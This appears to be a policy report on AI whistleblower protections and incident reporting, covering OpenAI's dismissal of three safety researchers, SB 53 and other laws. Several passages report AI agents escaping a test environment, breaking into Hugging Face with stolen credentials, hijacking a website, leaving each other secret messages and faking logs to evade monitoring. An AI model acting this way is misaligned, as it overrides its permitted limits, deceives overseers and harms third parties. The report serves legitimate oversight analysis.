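Officials seem to use the reports more to look up people they already suspect than to find new suspects. Tax investigators told FinCEN that 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who already appeared in suspicious activity reports or other financial filings, such as the automatic reports of large cash transactions. But only 11.7% of their investigations started with a filing.

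The FBI's figures are similarly low. Subjects of five of its main programmes, including those on complex financial crime and terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or roughly 0.4% of those filed. This share understates the reports' value, because other agencies use them too and an old report may become useful years later. A survey of about 1,400 users found that 91% considered the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate limits what it can show.

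### How the arrangements compare

| | Auditor under Section 10A | Data protection officer | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off a report | A likely illegal act, material to the accounts, that the company fails to put right | Nothing automatic | Suspicion of a crime, usually involving $5,000 or more |
| Overseer's discretion | Has to judge whether the conditions apply, then must report if the company does not | Decides whether to contact the authority | Has to judge whether something is suspicious, then must report |
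| Time limit | One business day for the company, one more for the auditor | None | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect |
| How the law protects secrets | The SEC keeps the notice non-public | The officer has a duty of confidentiality | Nobody may tell the subject |
| How the law protects the overseer | No private lawsuits over the report | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | No civil liability for reporting |

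Section 10A is the best evidence that a law can make overseers report the companies that pay them. The millions of reports from banks are much weaker evidence, because a bank usually loses little by reporting a customer. Data protection officers have a strong formal position, but the survey did not measure how often they take a problem to the regulator against their managers' wishes.

The difference between five reports a year and 4.8 million comes partly from the number of organisations, since about 335,000 financial firms and others file reports with FinCEN, and partly from what triggers a report. An auditor has to conclude before reporting that an act was probably illegal and material, and that the company failed to deal with it, whereas a bank has to report a suspicion even if it has already closed the account.

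If an AI developer had a chance to fix problems before they were reported, as companies do under Section 10A, most routine findings would never reach the regulator. This approach would work badly for harm that can't be undone. If someone has stolen a model's weights, the company can repair the security flaw within a day, but the government still needs to know about the theft. A reporting duty that applied only to illegal acts would also leave out many problems, because a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

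A low reporting threshold would bring in more of these cases. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator would not receive millions of reports, but each one could take scarce experts days to understand. If the regulator fined developers heavily for failing to report but did not penalize unnecessary reports, a developer could send every odd test result and leave the regulator to find the important one.

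Suspicious activity reports are also a poor model for protecting technical secrets. Suspects are not told about the reports, but 464 government agencies can search them in FinCEN's database. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports, and a senior FinCEN official later received a prison sentence for passing reports to a BuzzFeed journalist. The leak exposed private financial details and embarrassed several large banks. A similar leak of working methods for getting past a model's safeguards could help people carry out attacks, so reports containing those methods would need to be limited to far fewer readers.

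## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They and the company disagree about what company policy allowed. OpenAI safety researchers who talked to outside experts that year had only that policy and their own sense of what was normal to guide them, whereas the law specifies what an auditor or a bank's compliance officer should report and to whom.

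### The Hugging Face breach and METR's inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. ABC News reports that the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task. California later sued OpenAI, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

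Months before the breach, executives dismissed warnings from two employees that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives wanted to test fast so that the models would ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October, which relays this account from The New York Times. Constantin does not name the two employees, and there is no reason to assume that they were among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

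Members of Congress had already asked about monitoring. In a letter dated 10 August and published by his office, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. OpenAI replied around the end of August. According to the October letter, which Casar also led, the reply did not mention the two employees' warnings. OpenAI had chosen what to tell Congress, and nobody inside the company had a separate duty to report what it left out.

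OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the breach, with Korbak as its technical point of contact. METR published a report on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, made its own assessment. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar shows that OpenAI cited both in its reply to Congress, along with a blog post and a presentation at a security conference.

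On 2 September, Representative Casar wrote that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a letter asking OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, whether it had refused METR or Redwood anything, and whether those two organizations had seen all the prompts and all the logs of how the agents worked together (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). His concerns included an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

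METR could not demand records from OpenAI as an inspector general can from an agency, so it depended on people inside the company to explain what records existed. If a contact in Korbak's position knew of revealing logs from just outside the period the company had agreed to share, mentioning them would help METR ask for them, but executives might regard even that as a disclosure.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

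The first reports of the dismissals, including CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), appeared on 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which promised an external auditor. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) contrasts these promises with the dismissals and accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators, then punishing people for sharing it.

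That is a fair challenge, but an agreement to work with evaluators does not let every employee decide what the evaluators see. Koch and the co-authors also help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. OpenAI first said it dismissed the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI answered the next day with a public statement and, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, an internal memo. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the public statement, in which OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear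 policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers describe different events, as shown in the table, which combines their letter with their separate public statements, as reported by ABC News and Koch.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models through their written reasoning; METR's technical contact | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
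| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Tested whether models behave as intended; helped investigate the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations |

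All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and did not deal with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". In their letter, they also deny being the source of a leak to the press. Balesni had been working with executives and the board on a commitment by several companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it.

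Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited the handling of sensitive information, but they dispute whether anyone broke a rule. ABC News noted that OpenAI's statement was no more specific about the reason. Four weeks after the first reports, the House Democrats were still asking what the researchers had shared and with whom.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The researchers deny *sharing confidential* information, while OpenAI accuses them of *mishandling sensitive* information. Someone can mishandle information without sharing anything confidential, for example by sending a harmless technical answer through an unapproved app. Wang might have broken a rule by opening the email even though nothing left the company. A mistake she reported within minutes may not justify dismissal, but OpenAI may have had other reasons in her case.

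Balesni's account is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. A rule on sensitive information limits what an employee may tell outsiders, whereas "speaking too much" suggests that OpenAI objected to how often he spoke to them. If OpenAI did give him that reason, it was enforcing a broader rule than its public statement describes. But this is Balesni's recollection, and a manager may have been summarising a longer list of complaints.

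Balesni believes the three researchers were dismissed for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. The suspicion is reasonable, since two of them had worked on an inquiry into one of the company's worst failures. But in their letter, the researchers describe a company that had encouraged open disagreement and the use of outside expertise. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term Wang had coined. This account equally supports OpenAI's claim that it does not dismiss people simply for speaking out and the researchers' claim that the norms had changed by October.

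### The Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt

According to press reports summarised by Constantin, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The chats were on the encrypted messaging app Signal and were set to delete each message after a chosen time.

People who worry about security often use this setting because a thief who steals their phone will find less on it. But with the messages deleted, OpenAI could not use them to confirm that its secrets were safe, and the researchers could not use them to clear themselves. A company investigating a possible leak has reason to worry about missing messages, especially between its staff and an outside organisation. However, using the setting does not by itself show that the researchers told Greenblatt anything confidential.

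The chats are easier to explain because Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, was one of the two organisations whose assessments OpenAI had cited to Congress. OpenAI had therefore already accepted that some people there would examine the breach. That does not mean any OpenAI researcher could discuss any subject with any Redwood employee on a private phone. Whether these chats were permissible depends on what they were about, whether Greenblatt was working on the assessment, and what OpenAI and Redwood had agreed.

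Checking the phones may also have discouraged other staff from having even permitted conversations with evaluators, since they might expect the company to read their messages. Homeland Security's inspector general faced a similar problem when his investigators had to name the people they were looking into. OpenAI could have avoided much of this by giving staff and evaluators an approved messaging system that kept a record only someone outside the teams under review could read.

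### Who could approve a disclosure

A technical contact such as Korbak receives follow-up questions that nobody can foresee when an inquiry begins. An evaluator may ask what an unfamiliar log entry means, or whether a similar error has happened before. Someone has to decide whether each answer may leave the company. Letting the contact decide keeps the inquiry moving quickly, but the company then relies on one person's judgement. If every answer needs approval from lawyers or executives, the company can delay or narrow an inquiry into its own conduct.

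OpenAI cited "established company procedures" but did not publicly explain who could have approved the researchers' contacts. Balesni seems to have decided for himself what to remove from his material. A specialist often knows best which technical details are dangerous, but may not notice what an outsider could work out by combining several harmless ones. A second reader would catch some of these combinations and could later confirm what the researcher had sent. That reader should not be a manager whose decisions the researcher is examining.

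The two sides also disagree about whether there was a clear boundary. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and that employees no longer know what is allowed. Both could be right if the written policy was strict but managers routinely let people ignore it. Employees learn rules partly from what happens to people who break them, so they can learn little from an unenforced policy about what will get them dismissed.

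If so, OpenAI could have announced a date for strict enforcement and dismissed only people who broke the policy after it. A warning would matter much less if the three had knowingly avoided a procedure that their colleagues followed. The policy's wording would not show which of these happened. It would help to know whether other contacts used Signal, whether managers knew, and whether anyone had told the three to stop.

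The researchers also argue that safety staff see risks first but need outside experts to help work out what to do about them. A researcher who has found a new way for a model to hide its reasoning may want to ask someone at METR whether other companies' models do the same. Waiting two weeks for permission could make that conversation useless. But the finding might also help a competitor or an attacker, and a well-meaning researcher can misjudge that risk. A rule could divide subjects into those staff may discuss freely, those that need approval and those they may never discuss. Staff would then at least know which conversations to delay.

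### Who investigated and who could review the decision

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the three researchers, two of whom had just helped investigate the company. The investigators may have been careful and honest, but they worked for a company with an interest in the outcome. To judge whether the inquiry was as thorough as OpenAI says, an outsider would need to know whether the investigators reported to executives involved in the Hugging Face failures, and whether the researchers could see and dispute the evidence against them.

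The committee that investigates inspectors general is more independent, but it took more than three years on Joseph Cuffari's case. A frontier developer could not reasonably let someone it suspected of leaking keep access to its most dangerous secrets for that long. It could suspend the person's access immediately, keep paying them, and have someone independent review the evidence before deciding whether to dismiss them. If the suspicion proved wrong, the company could restore access much more easily than it could undo a dismissal that has become front-page news.

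After their dismissal, the three researchers addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee was the natural place to appeal because it is part of the board, which has authority over the executives. The Safety Advisory Group looks less suitable because the chief executive chose its members, at least in 2024.

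The order of events also made a review harder, because once OpenAI had publicly accused the three of mishandling information, a committee that disagreed would have had to contradict the company's executives in public. If the committee had received the evidence before the dismissals, it could have asked for a warning or a change of duties without embarrassing anyone. OpenAI may have judged the case too urgent or too clear for that, but an independent reviewer could have tested that judgement too.

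METR is an evaluator with no authority over OpenAI's staff, so it could not act as a court of appeal. It also has an interest in keeping good contacts at the companies it examines. The dismissals could make its work harder even if OpenAI gives it more formal access. An engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job, reportedly over how he communicated with METR, may answer its questions but volunteer nothing else. METR would then receive every file it requested without learning about others it should have requested.

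### How the three differ from formal overseers

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni did some of an overseer's work. Korbak investigated why newer models had become harder to monitor, which could help engineers fix the problem and directors judge a release. Balesni's tests could reveal bad behavior in a model. But the three also helped create OpenAI's safety methods and strategy, work that a strict internal auditor would have to avoid. They had no known guarantee of access to the company's records, and no statute required them to report regularly to anyone outside it.

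The researchers also had less protection than a European data protection officer. If Korbak had held an equivalent position with a written right to talk to METR, OpenAI would have had to show that he had exceeded that right. He would still have needed a court or another outside body to enforce it.

The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which only partly fits the researchers' own account. The three say that OpenAI had made talking to outsiders part of their jobs. This would let them argue that the company had already permitted the disclosure, whereas a whistleblower would argue that the public interest justified it. California protects some safety staff who report serious risks, but an ordinary technical conversation with a private evaluator differs from a report to a government.

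The case is weak evidence about how a formal reporting channel would perform, since OpenAI does not seem to have given the three researchers one. It is better evidence that informal arrangements are fragile. A researcher can spend months building a useful relationship with an evaluator on the understanding that managers approve, and then find that the company's account of the arrangement differs from theirs.

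### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon took a different approach in September 2026, resigning from Anthropic and going public. Anthropic could no longer fire Coxon, and nobody could think Coxon was authorised to speak for the company.

Employees who resign lose access to information as well as their salary. They can no longer see new test results or check whether the company has fixed a problem, and what they know becomes less useful with every new model. The OpenAI researchers were valuable to METR because they were still inside the company. Had they resigned before speaking, they could have described the problem but not answered questions about new evidence.

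Someone who speaks to the public must leave out anything an attacker could use, and is usually still bound by a duty of confidentiality after leaving the job. These limits may exclude the most serious evidence, and the company can then call the accusation vague. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can examine more of the evidence, provided the company agrees that the conversation is allowed. However, public criticism reaches people whom an evaluator's report may not, including legislators who can hold hearings.

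A resignation and a dismissal also look different from inside the company. Staff may see a resignation as a choice they don't have to make themselves. The three researchers wrote that after OpenAI dismissed them, former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been normal a week earlier. The researchers are not impartial witnesses, but a company would have trouble measuring this fear because frightened employees are unlikely to tell their managers about it.

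### What has happened since

In their letter of 29 October, Casar and the other 19 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Refusing to answer would have few immediate consequences, because the signatories were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas by themselves.

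The promise they requested could also cause harm, because "safety information" might include a description of how to get past a model's safeguards. No company should promise to tolerate an employee sending that to whomever they choose. OpenAI could more safely promise to protect staff who give specified information to named recipients by an approved method.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to continue until independent oversight was in place. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face breach against its new monitors and that they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, although an incident that engineers have already studied is easier to catch than a new one. The monitors also help only if someone acts on their flags, and OpenAI had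 earlier told Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown systems. In the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026), researchers and security engineers respond to an alert and pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

With better monitors, the two employees would have had less need to warn about testing. But better monitors would not help an employee who thinks executives are ignoring them, or who wants to tell an evaluator that some models run unmonitored.

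California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on 16 November, could reveal more of the facts. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested these allegations.

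The complaint's introduction covers the breaches and OpenAI's testing, not the dismissals. But the dispute over documents shows why a contact inside the company is useful to investigators. The attorney general has legal powers that METR lacks, yet still complains of not knowing the full number and nature of the incidents. Someone who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation could tell the state's lawyers which records exist and how to identify them in a subpoena, without handing over the records.

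The same issue will soon arise with the external auditor that OpenAI has agreed to hire by 31 December under the White House accord. Altman's support for "employee-like access" could help the auditor see more documents, but it does not establish which of the auditor's questions an OpenAI engineer may answer immediately, or who will settle the matter if a manager later objects.

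## Laws that let AI staff and developers report to governments

The researchers OpenAI dismissed had talked to private evaluators. California's Senate Bill 53 would probably have protected them if they had instead reported a serious danger to the state's attorney general. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, allows some employees to report dangers to the attorney general or the federal government and requires the company to report certain incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services.

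### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

Under the text in AGORA, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

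A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
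- evade the control of its developer or user

The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or evaluators such as METR. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress, whom inspectors general rely on.

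Whether someone counts as a covered employee depends on their job. Suppose two engineers see a test in which a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. One assesses such risks and the other designs the app. If the company has broken no law, only the first can report the danger with protection. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency, so either engineer could report with protection that the company had ignored its published safety framework.

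The boundary between the two is unclear. The institute points out that everyone in information security arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights, but a court might limit the term to a small safety team. Contractors do not qualify, so under the mixed arrangement that Gomez and colleagues favour, the chief audit executive would have protection, but not the outside specialists who run the tests.

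The high threshold for harm may also discourage reports. Engineers can rarely calculate whether a new kind of failure could kill 51 people or 49, and the institute expects that uncertainty to deter some of them. SB 53 does let employees disclose a catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt. San Francisco Public Press says, in a comparison with other safety laws, that SB 53 does not protect people who speak up before harm occurs, but that seems to be a misreading. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" require harm, but that term determines who is covered and what companies must report, not what employees may disclose.

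An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can grant a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and must consider whether the case would frighten other employees into silence. This test is easier to meet than the one the dismissed inspectors general failed when they asked Judge Reyes to reinstate them. But the institute puts the maximum fine for retaliation at only $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking the law's other rules.

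### What the late amendments removed

Earlier versions of the law protected many more people. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a draft that covered contractors as well as employees, and San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the special protection to employees in risk roles. The final law also cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for outside audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described these audits as annual checks on whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

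Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. This concern has some merit, since people in risk roles are the most likely to understand what they have seen. But protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors who do the same work, because SB 53 protects disclosures only to government bodies and people inside the company.

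### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must give anyone who reports monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

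This is better than having a safety team that can reach the board only through the chief executive. The monthly updates also help an employee decide when to stop waiting and report to the attorney general, which the law allows at any time.

SB 53 does not prevent a company from putting its own lawyers in charge of the anonymous channel. Nor does it expressly forbid the company to work out who sent a report, which may be easy in a small team. The institute also found that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a vague suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

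### What companies must tell the state

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the state can be very short and includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

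Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This summary is the nearest equivalent in SB 53 to an inspector general's semiannual report, but the company writes it.

SB 53's reporting threshold leaves out some serious events. A company must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy its best model without the company having to report it. The institute also notes that companies do not have to report a danger that has not yet caused harm, although a covered employee may. The law therefore relies on employees to give the earliest warnings, at risk to their careers.

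SB 53 exempts these reports, and those from covered employees, from public records requests. Staff at the Office of Emergency Services may read reports on internal use only if they need to. State officials can pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. But as the institute points out, the law does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to employees who report outside the company, though the attorney general must protect their anonymity in the annual summary.

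### How California has used the law so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside the industry, made the first public accusation of an SB 53 violation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident" it had complied. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI.

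Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the July breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm or damage on a huge scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk. In July, they thought the breach might satisfy the conditions on deception and testing, but considered the increase in risk the hardest condition to meet.

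The case for requiring a report has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. METR published this more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. It is still debatable whether the breach demonstrated a material increase in *catastrophic* risk, and this illustrates a flaw in the rule, which is that officials need details to decide whether an incident qualifies but may receive them only if it does.

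In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state has sued OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), but a court could decide the case without settling whether the breach was reportable.

The number of covered employees who have come forward is not yet public. The attorney general must publish anonymous, combined figures every year, beginning in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California must still ensure that the government gets enough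 information about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience handling confidential company reports, but not judging AI models.

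The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law extends to contractors and covers significant harm to even one person. On paper, a contractor who tests models in New York therefore has better protection than one in San Francisco.

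Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes whistleblower rules much like California's, including an anonymous internal channel. Companies must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This standard makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year and send the state a redacted copy of the audit.

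Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York and Illinois will hear about qualifying incidents sooner than California does, but not about more of them. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been harmed. If a full report would interfere with handling an incident, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later.

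### The European Union

Frontier developers that sell their models in Europe also have duties there. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, summarises the European and Californian rules on incidents, testing and whistleblowing. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

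The Code of Practice, whose commitment on assurance to the board came up earlier, turns "undue delay" into deadlines for the companies that sign it. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

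Companies must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, so the first report can be brief and leave sensitive details for later. The cybersecurity category fits the Hugging Face breach much better than anything in SB 53. However, applying the EU's rules to an unreleased model could be complicated. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and Arnold and Llerena note that the Act also allows the EU to share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

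In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a model's developer, including its staff, can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can stay anonymous while exchanging encrypted messages with officials, so officials can ask them questions, which isn't possible with an anonymous letter.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, shareholders and board members. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. Whistleblowers do not have to complain inside the company first. The authority that receives a report must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and normally give them feedback within three months. Revealing a trade secret in a report is lawful if the report meets the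 directive's conditions.

The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, though many dangers could count as breaches because of the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. It also works through the national laws of member states, and most frontier developers employ their safety staff outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company dismissed them for it. SB 53's list of recipients does not include a European authority.

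### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, both groups could report a violation of federal rules, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology.

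The bill would fill two of the gaps in SB 53. An employee could report poorly protected model weights before any theft, and would not have to estimate whether a danger could kill more than 50 people. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley says that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going to the federal government, including Congress, and that 22 groups have backed the bill. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no progress on the bill as of June 2026, more than a year after the Senate referred it to committee.

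The FRONTIER Act instead relies mainly on companies and outside verifiers to report. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others on 23 July 2026. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce. The definition of an incident omits several of the states' conditions. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody got hurt. The government would therefore hear about a theft of weights that SB 53 does not cover, and probably about the Hugging Face breach.

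#### What the verifiers would report

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire an independent verification organisation. This private body would hold a federal licence to assess whether the developer's safety measures reduce catastrophic risk enough. It could see unredacted records at any time, a right that METR lacked at OpenAI. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend work on the model or restrict its use. These emergency orders could last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could be renewed.

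The verifier would also submit assessment reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires rules for sending them securely and protecting the trade secrets in them.

The verifier's access may be the most useful part of the bill for an internal overseer. If an overseer recorded in an audit that managers had ignored a warning, a verifier who knew about the audit could ask for it, so the overseer would not need to send it anywhere.

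The bill would do less for whistleblowers. A forerunner from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections, but Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no section on them. The July bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, employees would have no violations of them to report, even if the protection for reporting catastrophic risks survived.

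### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that government cannot keep up with the technology alone. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" instead of rules that would soon be out of date. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the division of labour, in which specialists examine the companies while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a risk is imminent. Both arguments have merit, because a regulator that had to recruit its own experts would compete with the developers for them, and several verifiers could try different methods.

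Competition among verifiers is dangerous because a developer that can choose its verifier has reason to prefer a lenient one, and a verifier that gets a model suspended may lose its client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Company auditors also depend on their clients for fees, and they rarely report those clients to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Few AI developers meet the spending threshold, so a verifier might have only one client.

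The bill tries to counter this by making verifiers depend on the government too. They would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether they are. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put warnings in writing, but it could also encourage defensive reporting of the kind banks practise.

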